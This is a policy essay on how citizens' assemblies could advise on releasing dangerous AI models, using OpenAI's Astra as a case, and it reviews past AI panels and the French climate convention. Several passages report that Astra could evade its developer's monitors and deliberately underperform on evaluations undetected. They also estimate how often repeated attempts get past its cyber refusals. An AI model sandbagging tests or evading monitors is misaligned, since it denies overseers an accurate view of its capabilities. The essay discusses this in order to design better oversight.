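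Those 27 days contained four weekends. Ovadya and colleagues describe an imaginary British assembly on AI in which 100 people deliberate for 60 hours over six full days and four evenings. It would just have fitted if the organisers had recruited the members, prepared the briefings and booked the witnesses by the evening of 7 August. Real assemblies take longer. The OECD's average from first meeting to last is 6.6 weeks, or 46 days, not counting recruitment. A European Commission panel of about 150 people on democracy, whose subjects included AI, took three months to hold three sessions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

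An assembly meeting in August would also have had to discuss Astra's safeguards before they were finished and without the fullest account of them. OpenAI was still strengthening and testing them that month, and it held back the details for the system card, the document on a model's testing that a developer publishes at launch.

But the 27 days are only the time available to respond to a finding about one model. OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two years and eight months before the warning about Astra. At any point in between, a convenor could have asked an assembly what should happen when a model became this dangerous.

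### Ways to give advice in time

An assembly can agree in advance on what should happen when a model reaches a stated capability, and officials can apply its advice when one does. The members can take as long as they like, but they won't know the particular case, so their rule may fit it badly. Somebody also has to declare that the trigger has occurred. With Astra this was OpenAI, applying a threshold it had written itself. The wording of the trigger matters because it determines when the rule takes effect. For Astra, a rule triggered when the developer could not exclude a capability would have taken effect on 7 August, while one that required confirmation would have taken effect on 1 September, two days before the release.

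A standing panel already has members in place when a new development occurs. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American council of 100 randomly selected people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions" like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, and developers would have to adopt one to win certain federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

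Such a council could respond quickly, but it gives up some of the advantages of a lottery. Most people already decline an invitation to serve for a few weekends, and far fewer could accept one for two years. Companies would have two years to get to know the members. The members would also become specialists of a sort, so their views would be weaker evidence of what an ordinary person would think after a fair briefing. If only a government agency can call the council back, the agency controls what the council considers.

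A cheaper version would keep the organisers and experts in place and draw new members for each subject. Brussels already has much of this structure. The fourth edition of its climate assembly, with about 65 residents, takes up digital policy in autumn 2026. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes an expert body that oversees the quality of the assembly's content and process. Keeping the organisers and experts saves set-up time, but new members still have to be drawn by lottery and briefed, so this version would probably miss a 27-day deadline.

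Short online sessions are faster than in-person deliberation, which Landemore says may take too long. She would start online, and points to a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week. Those users were interviewed separately, so nobody had to answer another participant's objection. Live online discussion would make that exchange possible. A panel recruited beforehand could hold three evening sessions in a fortnight, which is enough time to choose between options that somebody else has prepared, but too little to question witnesses properly or write new options. Even the mass consultation that opens Landemore's plan would take months to produce a draft.

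A review after release has no such deadline, and its members can examine what happened instead of forecasts, but it comes too late to prevent the release. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published.

Developers can keep making deployment decisions after a model's first release, though. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders. On 29 September it added a section to Astra's system card on "dots", which OpenAI (2026) describes as always-on agents powered by the model. Each such extension is a new deployment decision, so a panel that reviews one stage can still advise on the next.

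A convenor who can adopt only one of these remedies should choose the rule agreed in advance, because it is the only one that lets newly drawn members deliberate at full length before a release.

### Evidence that members may not see

Some of the evidence for a deployment decision is secret for good reason. During one evaluation, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers on 1 September. If an assembly member leaked the details of an unrepaired flaw, even by accident, a criminal could exploit it. True information that is dangerous to spread is called an information hazard. Leaking a trade secret, by contrast, mainly hurts the company, which therefore has an incentive to call much of its information a trade secret.

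Members don't need all of this material to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They need to know that an attack is possible, but not how to carry it out. OpenAI itself disclosed that Astra had built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and that, in adversarial tests, the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't tell what it left out.

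A government could give members security clearance to see everything. But vetting takes time, and anyone it excluded would lose their chance of a seat, which would make the assembly less representative. Cleared members also couldn't fully explain their reasons to the public. And the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people cleared. If each member independently had a 1% chance of revealing something, the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with five members and 63% with 100. It would be better to clear about five members, chosen by lot from the assembly, and ask them only whether the summary given to the others was fair, since that task doesn't require them to represent the country.

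Independent evaluators could examine the secret material, write that summary, and answer the members' questions. This became easier to arrange in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global assembly on how fast AI should advance. They object that a rival developer or government won't trust evaluators who are hired by the developers and judge against the developers' own thresholds. Assembly members have the same reason for doubt. The convenor should therefore choose and pay the evaluators, let the members write the questions, and ensure that the report lists anything the developer refused to show.

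A convenor can avoid most of the problem by asking a question that members can answer without secret information. Members assume that a model has a certain capability and say what should follow. They can't then support or oppose a particular release, because they don't know whether the real model has that capability. For most advisory assemblies, the benefit outweighs this limitation. An assembly needs members cleared to see secret information only if the convenor wants a verdict on an actual model.

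### A worked remit

Suppose that a national government wants advice on models with dangerous cyber capability. The imaginary assembly in Ovadya and colleagues' example considers how Britain should address the risks of AI persuasion, which is a fair subject but doesn't prepare an official for any particular decision. A narrower remit might read:

> Suppose independent tests show that a general-purpose AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Under what conditions, if any, should the government let the developer release it? Who should get access first, what must the developer show before each wider release, and when must it withdraw access? You may recommend that nobody release such a model. We are not asking whether any existing model fits this description.

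The description follows OpenAI's threshold, but a government testing body should write the precise test. Otherwise a developer could change the rule by editing its own framework.

The members would need evidence on several points:

- What the capability means in practice. An evaluator could demonstrate an attack on a flaw that the maintainers have already repaired, which would teach the members nearly as much as a live one without endangering anybody.
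- What defenders gain from early access. The people who run security for a hospital, a bank and a small water company could explain how long it takes them to install a repair.
- How well the safeguards stop misuse, according to testers whom the developer doesn't pay.
- What the safeguards cost honest users. Axios reports that Astra's may ask people using ChatGPT to review a flagged action, but simply stop the task for customers who reach the model through the API, the connection that other software uses.
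- What a delay would achieve. If rivals are about to release an equally capable model, holding back one developer may gain defenders only a few weeks.

Members would need help interpreting the figures on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker had the same 8.5% chance on every attempt, and nothing else stood in the way, they would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.915⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, such as systems that monitor accounts. So the evaluator should tell members how often a persistent attacker gets past all the layers together.

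A recommendation that developers should be cautious is too vague for an official to apply. Stelling and colleagues describe a more usable form, in which a measured level of danger requires a measured level of protection. Assembly members could write their recommendations that way and attach a check and a consequence to each. The figures in this table are invented, and a real assembly would choose its own.

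| Condition | Who checks it | If the developer does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Security teams in essential services have had access for 60 days before the public gets it | Cybersecurity agency | Public release waits |
| Testers with full knowledge of the safeguards spend two weeks trying to obtain a working attack, and fail | Government testing body | Only vetted users get access |
| Maintainers have had 90 days to repair any serious flaw that the model found in testing | Cybersecurity agency | Public release waits, unless the repairs are ready sooner |
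| The developer has shown in a drill that it can suspend all access within an hour | Government testing body | Nobody outside the developer gets access |
| No serious attack has used the model since the last extension of access | Cybersecurity agency | Access returns to the previous stage until a review |

Members would mainly advise on the order of access and the length of the waiting periods, since these weigh one group's interests against another's. Specialists would define a "working attack" and a "serious flaw". The drawback of the waiting periods is that they can delay public release. If defenders had received Astra on 7 August, the 60-day rule would have delayed its public release until 6 October at the earliest, 33 days after the actual release.

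The word "release" would make the advice hard to apply, because the remit describes what a model can do, but the public gets a model with safeguards. OpenAI made Astra broadly available with protections meant to block dangerous requests, and kept the advanced cyber functions for selected users. A developer that does this could argue that the public version doesn't fit the description, so the 60 days don't apply. Whether it is right depends on how well the safeguards will hold. Testers who fail to break them in two weeks can't promise that nobody will in two months, and the developer knows more about the safeguards than the official does. The members could extend the rule to restricted versions, but it would then delay harmless ones too.

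The trigger also depends on tests revealing what a model can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, although it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in general. If a later model hid its cyber capability during the government's tests, it would appear not to fit the description in the remit, and officials would have no reason to apply any of the conditions.

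## Citizens' assemblies and panels already held on AI

Panels on AI so far have addressed much broader questions than the one considered here. Their members have discussed what AI may do to jobs, hospitals and copyright, usually for a convenor with no power to carry out their recommendations. Some AI companies, which do have power over their own products, have also consulted groups of the public, but in formats quite different from a citizens' assembly.

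### Public panels

The best-documented case is an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran the sessions. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over. Of these, 734 filled in an online questionnaire about AI, and 177 (2.5% of those invited) said they were willing to attend. The median in the OECD's database is 4%. The organisers partly blame short deadlines and the technical subject for the low response to the questionnaire.

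A weighted lottery then filled the 40 seats. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the members, so the weighting more than corrected the excess of graduates among volunteers. It did less to correct the shortage of people who placed themselves clearly on the right, who were 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members (three people). The organisers had also asked all respondents what they thought of AI, but they didn't weight the lottery by the answers. Their report doesn't compare the volunteers' opinions with those of other respondents, so it doesn't show whether people enthusiastic or worried about AI were more likely to volunteer.

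The members met for four days over two weekends. Their only brief was the general subject of AI, and they chose their own issues, which formed eight groups by the end of the second day and five on the third. On the fourth day they wrote, debated and approved their proposals. By the report's count there are 20, although its English translation lists 19. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person.

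The main expert was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, who spoke on the first two days and was one of the organisers. In one proposal, the members called for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have wanted this anyway. In the questionnaire, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, more than trusted any other kind of organisation, and in the exit survey members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a convenor that supplies the main expert and stands to gain from the recommendations has a conflict of interest, and it could have avoided this fairly easily by asking someone from another institution to give the main talks.

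On average, members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. The change was statistically significant, but the exit survey covered only the members, so it can't show whether the discussions, the choice of speakers or something else caused it. The EPFL AI Center intends to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. It can do little more, since a university can't create a federal office or change copyright law, and the Swiss government did not commission the assembly.

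IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened an Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* describes the 24 jurors as representative of the Irish population. They met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on how the health service should use AI. The main one was a statutory regulator that would set standards, license the use of AI, monitor it and impose penalties. They also wanted a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public and advise on the use of health data.

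IPPOSI could only pass these recommendations on. The jurors wrote an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise, and IPPOSI's chairwoman called on the government to start work at once on a national strategy that reflected the jurors' priorities. A senior health service official on the jury's oversight panel welcomed its emphasis on keeping people at the centre of care. His support may help the recommendations inside the health service, but it doesn't commit ministers to act on them.

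Two earlier panels met close to important political decisions but had little chance to influence them. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to London in November 2023, during the week when governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. This People's Panel on AI followed public events around the summit and recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI and training to help people adapt to it. The summit's hosts had not asked for its advice. The Belgian government convened a panel of 60 residents chosen by lot, who met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what they wanted from European policy on AI. Negotiators had already agreed the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could affect later policy but not the Act.

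South Korea's government has a clearer plan for using the results. The Committee for Basic Society, a presidential body, is responsible for a programme to protect people's basic rights as AI spreads and to share the gains widely. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) reported on 8 September that the committee had recruited 200 people aged 15 or over by dialling random telephone numbers, with places allocated by sex, age and region. It reserved half the seats for people aged 15 to 34 because they will live with the changes for longest. That is a respectable reason, but it gives them far more seats than their share of the population, so the committee should publish separate results for younger and older members.

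Members were scheduled to spend ten days reading briefings, watching online lectures and questioning experts, then attend a conference on 19 and 20 September. They were asked what a "basic society" should look like in the age of AI, including income security, public services, jobs and how to pay for it. This wording assumes that there should be a basic society, so a member who preferred lower taxes and fewer guarantees would have had to challenge the premise before answering.

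In October, 20 panel members are to join 20 experts to turn the panel's conclusions into detailed proposals, which go to the committee in November. The committee plans to consult ministries about including the proposals in new policies. According to Yang, in *정부 "AI기본사회·미래 일자리 정책 방향 국민과 논의"*, a separate steering committee for public deliberation will also review the recommendations before they become final at the end of the year. Few panels on AI have had such a direct route into government. However, experts and officials will have several opportunities to change the text after most of the 200 members have stopped taking part. If the government publishes the panel's own conclusions beside the final version, outsiders can see what changed.

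Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes another Korean assembly, in which 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district deliberated on climate policy. It is easy to mistake for a panel on AI because an AI system helped the residents by sorting and summarising comments from other citizens.

### Company projects

People who distrust AI companies may not trust a panel that one of them runs. In the Swiss survey, only 10% of respondents trusted technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly, and barely 2% trusted social media companies. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in trust between these companies and universities is very large.

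Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that competition between large companies could push aside ordinary people's concerns about consent, security and privacy. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, argue that companies still have an interest in sharing some decisions with the public. They say that doing so costs much less than reacting to new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust, and that it can settle controversial questions on which staff and outside groups are deadlocked. This is a plausible motive for asking the public how a chatbot should handle a sensitive cultural topic, but a weaker one for asking whether to release a profitable model, because a public refusal would cost the company much more.

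Meta's Community Forums are the largest of the company projects. Landemore reports that the first, held in 2022 on harassment in Meta's virtual reality service, had nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, helped run it. Meta held two more on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open a chatbot should be with its users, how it should handle cultural differences and how long a company should keep people's data.

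Participants in the first forum deliberated online in small groups. The forums were designed to collect considered opinions, which makes them useful for finding out how people see a trade-off once they have discussed it. But opinions aren't recommendations, so Meta could study the results without having to accept or reject anything specific.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, launched in 2023, was a competition for research grants. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI funded 10 to prototype ways of consulting the public about AI. The programme had no single panel, no common question and no set of recommendations for OpenAI to answer. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that OpenAI never continued it on a scale that matched the company's reach.

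Anthropic went further than either company by training a model on principles the public wrote. In 2023 it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 people, chosen to be broadly representative of the United States, proposed principles for a model and voted on one another's proposals online. They heard no witnesses and didn't meet to discuss the proposals, so the experiment was closer to a survey in which respondents write some of the questions than to a citizens' assembly.

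Staff merged the duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. They compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well at language and mathematics, so the public's text was at least good enough to train on. The tests don't show whether a deliberating assembly would have written a better text, and bias is only one of many things that matter in a released model.

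Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one clause of the text, about people with disabilities, to train a deployed model. A small internal team again wrote the company's January 2026 constitution.

In all these projects the company decided when to consult the public, what to ask and what to do with the answer. It could also choose subjects on which any likely answer was acceptable. Harassment in virtual reality and the principles for a research model are worth asking about, but neither consultation put a major release at risk.

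### What the panels recommended

The public panels made similar recommendations. The Swiss members asked for a federal office and an independent audit body, the Irish jurors for a regulator and a commissioner, and the British panel for a global institution. All three also wanted better public education or awareness of AI. The Irish jurors insisted that AI in healthcare should always work alongside people and never replace them. In their preamble, the Swiss members expressed a similar idea with the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on the decisions AI systems can make by themselves.

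Work is another common subject. The Swiss assembly made it one of its five issues, and the Korean committee put it on its panel's agenda. *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists as a main concern whether workers or employers will benefit from the labour that AI saves.

A poll could have found much of this agreement, which makes it less impressive. Before the Swiss assembly began its four days of deliberation, 70% of survey respondents already wanted public authorities to strictly control AI development, and 90% wanted AI systems to always tell users that they were dealing with a machine. The assembly added more where it proposed specific measures, such as a levy or a label, that its members would probably not have thought of when answering a questionnaire.

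Even these measures vary in how much an official could do with them.

| Swiss proposal | What an official could do with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Create a federal office for AI and new technologies | Draft a plan for the office | Its legal powers and budget |
| Tax or levy providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Study possible models | How to show that one provider caused a loss, and how much it should pay |
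| Label human-made work with a tamper-proof digital signature | Run a trial with publishers or artists | How to prove that the person who signed a work made it without AI |
| Let authors refuse the use of their work by AI | Propose a change to copyright law | Whether refusal covers models already trained on the work |
| Set up a task force of officials, police and independent experts against cybercrime | Appoint the members | Which crimes come first, and with what money |

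The proposals for an office and a task force specify who should act but not what they should do. A technical adviser could have pointed out a practical difficulty with the labelling proposal, which is that a digital signature can show who signed a file but not how that person produced it. The members had one day to write and approve all 20 proposals. They could have settled many of these points if they had chosen only five, or if they had been given a third weekend and an official to tell them which details were missing.

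The regulator that the Irish jury recommended seems more usable, because its duties, which include licensing, monitoring, penalties and published compliance reports, are specific enough for a minister to put in a bill. Confining the jury to healthcare must have helped. Members who discuss AI in one public service can ask who runs it, who supervises it now and what goes wrong, without also having to cover copyright and cybercrime in the same weekend, as members discussing AI in general do. The jurors also recommended that hospitals have contingency plans in case an AI system fails, which would probably not have come out of a discussion of AI as a whole.

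None of these convenors asked members whether a developer should release, delay or halt an advanced model. The British panel came closest in place and time, but its brief was general. The companies make such decisions regularly but asked their panels about other things.

In the earlier Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and about four in ten named preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. The assembly's members could have raised the issue themselves, but none of their proposals deals with it directly. One possible reason is that Switzerland doesn't control the companies that build the most capable models, so members concentrated on what Swiss authorities could do. The briefings may also have mattered. The EPFL AI Center's list of topics for the talks includes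 the history of AI, how it works, the energy and data it needs, open models, regulation and digital sovereignty, but not loss of control or the testing of advanced models.

An open agenda is therefore a poor way to get advice on deployment decisions, even from people who are worried about them. Members tend to work on what the speakers have explained and what seems achievable. A convenor that wants to know when a dangerous model may be released has to ask that question and brief members on it.

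### Requests for a national assembly

Ireland, well known for its citizens' assemblies on marriage and abortion, may be the country most likely to hold a national assembly on AI. In December 2025, its parliament's joint committee on AI recommended an assembly on AI policy and ethics. According to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, this was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report, which also called for a National AI Office by August 2026. With so many recommendations, the government could easily delay this one.

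The committee repeated the request in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, a member of Fine Gael, one of Ireland's governing parties, also called for an assembly in the party's press release *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI would transform every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action", and he pointed to research in which children as young as 13 were worried about AI's effect on their job prospects and online safety. The government had evidently not set up an assembly by then, since he was still asking for one, but ministers find it harder to ignore a request from a member of a governing party than one from a campaign group.

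Geoghegan proposes a very wide subject for the assembly, covering AI, digitalisation and technology, and how the country should deal with the coming changes. Judging by the Swiss case, an assembly with this remit would probably make sensible but general proposals on education, work and a new public body. Ireland also has limited authority over advanced models, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An Irish assembly could still advise on something the state controls, such as how public services use AI, or on the position Irish ministers should take in Europe on the release of dangerous models. The committee's health and education hearings could help it choose a topic.

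The request from Edinburgh has less political weight. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a "stakeholder assembly" and doesn't describe the participants as chosen by lot. The participants recommended that the UK government establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. They asked the Scottish Government for other things, such as sustained investment in data and AI skills.

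In support of the idea, the University of Edinburgh cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60% of adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. That is a reason to give the public more influence, though not necessarily through an assembly. The event's designer, Oliver Escobar, specialises in minipublics, and people who accept an invitation to a day of structured deliberation probably like the format more than most. The report's more precise proposal, on health data, would require private companies to show a public benefit before using data from NHS Scotland, and would test each request for its value to society, business and science. An assembly could usefully discuss how to weigh those three benefits against each other.

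### How governments use ordinary consultations

Governments already ask the public about AI through open consultations, and how they have handled these gives some idea of how they might treat an assembly. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, looking at who replied, how well each government had prepared respondents, and whether officials could show that the comments had made a difference.

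The American consultation is the most relevant to advanced AI because it dealt with open model weights, which a developer can't recall once they are released. The government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and received 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Many people answered only a few of the questions. Aaronson and Moreno found little outreach beyond speeches in Washington and official channels. A senior official later said that the agency had "listened to concerns", but its final report didn't show how the comments had affected its conclusions.

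Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on a draft plan for the ethical use of AI and received 73 replies, more than half of them from academics. One respondent had trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final plan six days after the consultation closed. It told researchers that staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but the final text kept the draft's structure and didn't mark any changes, so nobody outside the ministry could check whether it had used any of them.

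Australia made more effort to consult the public. In 2023 it took comments on a discussion paper for two months, received 510 submissions, and held a virtual town hall and several roundtables. Its interim response in January 2024 linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. It also responded to individual submissions, including one from an anonymous member of the public.

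Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems fair for the United States and Colombia. It is a little harsh on Australia, which connected at least one measure to what people had asked for, although an advisory group that closed in September 2024 is a modest result. The evidence in all three cases also depends heavily on what officials chose to publish. There may be no public record that a comment changed a civil servant's mind, and a government can credit the public with an idea it already had.

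Only 32% of people in OECD countries think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to a figure Aaronson and Moreno quote.

An assembly's advice should be easier to answer than hundreds of submissions, because the members have already argued out some of their disagreements and officials have far less to read. A government that can sort 510 submissions and publish a response within six months, as Australia did, could answer 20 or 25 recommendations one by one. But the advice goes to the same officials and ministers, who are not obliged to follow it just because it came from a better process.

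## What became of the French climate convention's proposals

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known case of a leader promising in advance to act on an assembly's advice. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on its proposals "without filter", but his ministers, and later Parliament, changed or dropped most of them. Published estimates of the share adopted in full range from under 10% to 20%.

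### From the fuel protests to 149 proposals

In November 2018 a planned rise in the carbon tax set off the gilets jaunes (yellow vests) protests, which took place every Saturday for months. The protesters also resented a lower speed limit on rural roads and tax cuts for the rich. Macron suspended the tax rise. In April 2019 he took up a call from activists for a citizens' assembly on climate, and promised to send its proposals unfiltered to a referendum, to Parliament or straight into regulations. In return, the members had to write measures that were ready to use.

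In his letter, the prime minister asked the convention for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The organisers generated 300,000 telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 candidates for the 150 places, according to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), by thirty researchers who observed the convention. The quotas covered age, sex, education, job and home area but not views on climate, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the public was. Each member received €1,462 in total. The convention cost €6.7 million rather than the planned €4.5 million, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts its budget at nearly ten times that of the British climate assembly.

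The members met for seven three-day weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. The organisers divided them at random into five groups covering housing, work, transport, food and consumption, and each group wrote proposals for the whole convention to vote on. The convention approved 149 measures, nearly all with at least 85% support. A lower speed limit on motorways got 60%, and the members rejected one proposal, to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. The final report of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) records a vote of 95% in favour of the package.

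The members could also ask for a referendum on their measures. They voted against doing so for ordinary legislation, by majorities of 60% to 80%. Some argued that voters hadn't had the same briefings, others that people would vote for or against Macron, and many dreaded having to campaign. IDDRI, a French think tank, defended the decision, arguing that a referendum on a few controversial ideas would have broken up a coherent package. The members did request referendums on two changes to the constitution and on making "ecocide" (severe damage to the environment) a crime.

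### Who wrote the proposals

Between weekends, facilitators compiled each group's ideas, technical advisers assessed them, and a team of lawyers put them into legal language. The members then revised the result at the next session. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier assembly with a similar legal team.

The governance committee disagreed over whether the convention's members should vote on the lawyers' wording of their proposals. Representatives of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory chamber that hosted the convention, argued against it. Others on the committee wanted members to make the text their own. Under the compromise, members could veto a legal transcription in an online session if at least 15 of them voted against it. Sixty-eight members, fewer than half, took part and rejected 5 of the 95 transcriptions. At its last weekend, the convention voted on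 the proposals and their transcriptions together.

Hélène Landemore and a co-author, who both observed the convention, argue that its members acted as de facto legislators, the first citizens' assembly to do so in a large modern democracy. They cite the president's promise, a remit that called for legislative and regulatory measures, the legal team and an amendment procedure modelled on Parliament's. The qualification "de facto" matters because the members drafted laws, as civil servants do, but every measure still needed the approval of the government or Parliament.

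The two also argue that the members resisted capture by experts. The two attended all seven weekends and spoke with at least half the members, including 14 whom Landemore interviewed during the convention. They also used 16 structured interviews that researchers held afterwards. Their best example is the carbon tax. In a survey at the first weekend, 72 of 136 members supported raising it, and most of the experts who addressed them favoured it. At the second weekend a few members angrily interrupted a session on the tax, and the convention never returned to it. By the last weekend, 57% of those voting wanted a five-year moratorium on even discussing an increase. The housing group also made its advisers correct a draft after they added penalties the members hadn't discussed.

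There is also good evidence on the other side. The governance committee organised the work around energy demand, which left out nuclear power, the source of about 70% of French electricity. It chose most of the speakers and rarely had them challenge one another. Giraudet and colleagues saw advisers push some measures and discourage others, and heard one of the committee's two chairs speak as an expert. Members learned the voting rules only hours before the final votes and had to vote on measures in blocks, which made it harder to reject any single measure. The abstract of an earlier paper by observers, *Deliberating on Climate Action*, describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent.

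The political scientist Dimitri Courant, who also observed the convention, writes in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021) that speakers had very unequal time. An environment ministry official got 50 minutes, while a think tank that wanted less economic growth got 5. Members worked in five groups, so most also voted on measures they had never examined. The final report included detailed proposals for the future of the host institution, which have no obvious connection with emissions. The institution had an interest in the result because Macron had talked of replacing it.

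Of 63 members who answered a survey at the end, 27 said outside experts had proposed measures that members hadn't thought of, and 16 said the same of the legal and technical advisers. That doesn't show manipulation, since supplying ideas is part of an expert's job. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members remained responsible for the result. Landemore co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent check on her own account. Neither account could draw on the governance committee's meetings, which researchers weren't allowed to observe.

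The members most likely chose freely within an agenda that other people had largely set. The convention is weaker evidence that an assembly can resist industry, because companies had little need to win over the members when they could lobby the ministries afterwards. An assembly whose decisions were binding would give them a much stronger reason to try.

### What happened to "without filter"

On 29 June 2020, a week after the final vote, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He used three "jokers", as he called them, to reject the lower motorway speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution that he thought would place nature above individual liberties.

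Ministries then began to rewrite the rest. Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reports that members sometimes had to defend their proposals to government committees or lobbyists at short notice. In October the members wrote Macron an open letter asking him to keep his word. A petition by Cyril Dion, a film-maker who was one of the convention's official monitors, eventually collected more than 500,000 signatures. Macron replied in a December interview that a text doesn't become the Bible or the Quran just because 150 citizens wrote it.

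The government presented its climate bill in February 2021, and deputies in the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, by the activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier, reports that a committee chair from Macron's majority ruled out more than a quarter of these as off topic, including some that would have restored the convention's proposals. The Climate and Resilience Law passed in July. It banned some short domestic flights and encouraged people to buy electric cars and bicycles, but left out the convention's proposed ban on new airports.

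Macron also agreed to the convention members' request for a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution. He abandoned the plan because a constitutional referendum requires Parliament's consent, and the Senate would not give it. The members had rejected the referendums that he could have called most easily.

Macron lacked the power to keep part of his promise. The prime minister told the members at their first weekend that the constitution let no one bypass the government and Parliament, and Landemore herself calls the promise a bit foolish. But Macron had promised only to submit the proposals, not to get them adopted. He could have sent Parliament the members' text and let deputies amend it in public. Instead, ministries rewrote the proposals before Parliament saw them, and this broke his promise.

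### Why the counts of uptake differ

The published counts differ widely, although they all cover the same 149 proposals. The last row of the table comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), a study for the European Climate Foundation.

| Count | What it covers | Adopted unchanged | Changed or partly adopted | Not taken up |
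|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | The bill and executive measures | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| FranceInfo, cited by Grist | The July 2021 law only | 10 proposals (7%) | 36 (24%) | 103 not in the law (69%) |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Position two years after the convention | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Longer-term policy impact | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. Courant counted before the law had passed, so his total omits any measure the government adopted later. Averchenkova and colleagues could include four more years of policy. But timing can't explain why the share not taken up fell from 53% to 17% and then rose to 29%, unless the government adopted dozens of proposals within a year or so and later repealed many of them. Much of the difference must come from what each author counts as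 partial adoption.

The success rate also depends on which proposals are counted. The 10 that FranceInfo counted as unchanged are 7% of the 149 but 22% of the 46 that reached the law in some form. Counting only the law also misses proposals that belonged elsewhere, such as in the budget or in regulations. For example, the members' proposal to cut VAT on train tickets from 10% to 5.5% was a matter for the budget. Réseau Action Climat, a network of French environmental groups, records that deputies tried and failed to make this cut, although the Senate voted for it at first reading.

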